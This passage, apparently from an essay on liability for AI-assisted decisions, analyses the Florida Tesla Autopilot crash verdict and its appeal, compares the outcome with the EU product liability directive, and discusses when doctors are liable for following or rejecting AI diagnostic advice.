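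The plaintiffs also presented evidence about Tesla's marketing. Tesla had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Federal investigators later concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. In Tesla's own survey of 675 German drivers, 47 thought the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, although he had probably watched other videos online, including one in which drivers took their hands off the wheel. The marketing is therefore stronger evidence of how drivers in general could come to overestimate Autopilot than of how McGee did.

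In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The warnings in the manual seemed clear, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025), the plaintiffs could argue that the warnings were too hard to reach on the car's touchscreen. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that an earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Unlike that driver, Benavides and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot.

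On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding, had overridden the cruise control and was not looking at the road. It also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had only speculated that other features would have changed McGee's behaviour. It said that making manufacturers pay in such cases would discourage them from adding safety features. The Chamber of Commerce added that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms and could lead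 to rear-end collisions.

That last point answers the third alleged defect well, for the same reason that false alarms weaken the general case for automatic braking. It does not answer the complaint about driver monitoring, because Tesla had already detected McGee's inattention without a camera, and a longer lockout would not have required a new sensor.

Causation is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, as drivers of ordinary cars do. One of them thought that the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. He could still have crashed, but he would have known that the car was not steering itself, so it is plausible that he would have left the phone on the floor.

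The split fits the matching principle fairly well. McGee had the ability, authority and knowledge to stop, and in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Tesla had control earlier, when it decided where Autopilot would work and how soon a driver could switch it back on, and it had a record of McGee's behaviour. The exact figure of 33% is harder to defend, and another jury might easily have chosen 15% or 50%.

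In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another supporter of Tesla, argues that such damages require outrageous misconduct close to manslaughter, while strict product liability requires no fault. It adds that Tesla followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less responsible than the driver. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. These points are good reasons to doubt the $200 million award, but they don't show that Tesla should pay nothing.

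Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million. Even if the court does neither, Tesla may pay less than the jury ordered. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the company says a pre-trial agreement limits the amount.

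The plaintiffs replied in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was again urging the court to set the verdict aside.

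The new European directive would divide the compensation differently. In Florida, Tesla owes only its own share, and because the victims had already settled with McGee, they can't pursue him for the other $86 million. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim no less because someone else also contributed to the harm. If a court found that a defect in the car helped cause the crash, Tesla would owe the full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. That protects victims better, but it can make a company pay for most of a reckless driver's share. European awards would probably be much smaller, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

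### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor using a diagnostic system is in a different legal position from McGee, because courts judge her mainly against the practice of her profession. In England, she is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what she did, provided their view withstands logical analysis. American states use versions of a similar standard.

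In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019) worked out what this implies when an AI system recommends a treatment. The table shows the four situations in which the patient is harmed.

| The AI's recommendation | Was it right? | The doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects it | Yes |
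| Standard care | No | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care | No | Follows it | Yes |

A doctor's liability depends on whether she gave standard care, regardless of the AI's advice. Suppose a system recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug because it has found something rare in the patient's records. If she gives the usual dose and the patient dies, she is probably not liable, even if the system was right. If she gives the high dose and the system was wrong, she probably is liable.

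The doctor therefore has a reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange errors, but it wastes the system's advice in the unusual cases where it could help most. It is less certain that real jurors would decide this way, since mock jurors seem to care whether the doctor disagreed with a correct system.

The standard can also change. Once most radiologists use a system that reliably finds small tumours, a radiologist who ignores it may be departing from accepted practice. She would then need a good reason to disagree with it, and a busy doctor might accept a doubtful result instead. The law would in effect give the software more authority without anybody deciding that it should.

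Courts have heard few cases about injuries involving AI. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools*, searched American case law and found 51 cases about physical injuries linked to software, much of it simpler than current AI. Predictions about doctors' liability when they use AI therefore rest mostly on general principles.

One English case suggests how courts might treat a doctor who lacks the ability to check a system. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. In 1986, the Court of Appeal held that his inexperience did not lower the standard of care, but that he had met the standard by asking a senior colleague to check his work. The colleague negligently missed the mistake, and the health authority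 was responsible for that negligence.

The fixed standard conflicts with the matching principle because it can hold a doctor to a level of skill that he doesn't have. The court reasoned that patients are entitled to competent care from whoever fills the post. The conflict is less harsh in practice because the employer normally pays the damages and can decide whom to put in the post. A junior doctor who cannot tell whether an AI recommendation is sound could protect himself and the patient by asking someone who can, if the hospital still employs such a person and gives her time to check the recommendation.
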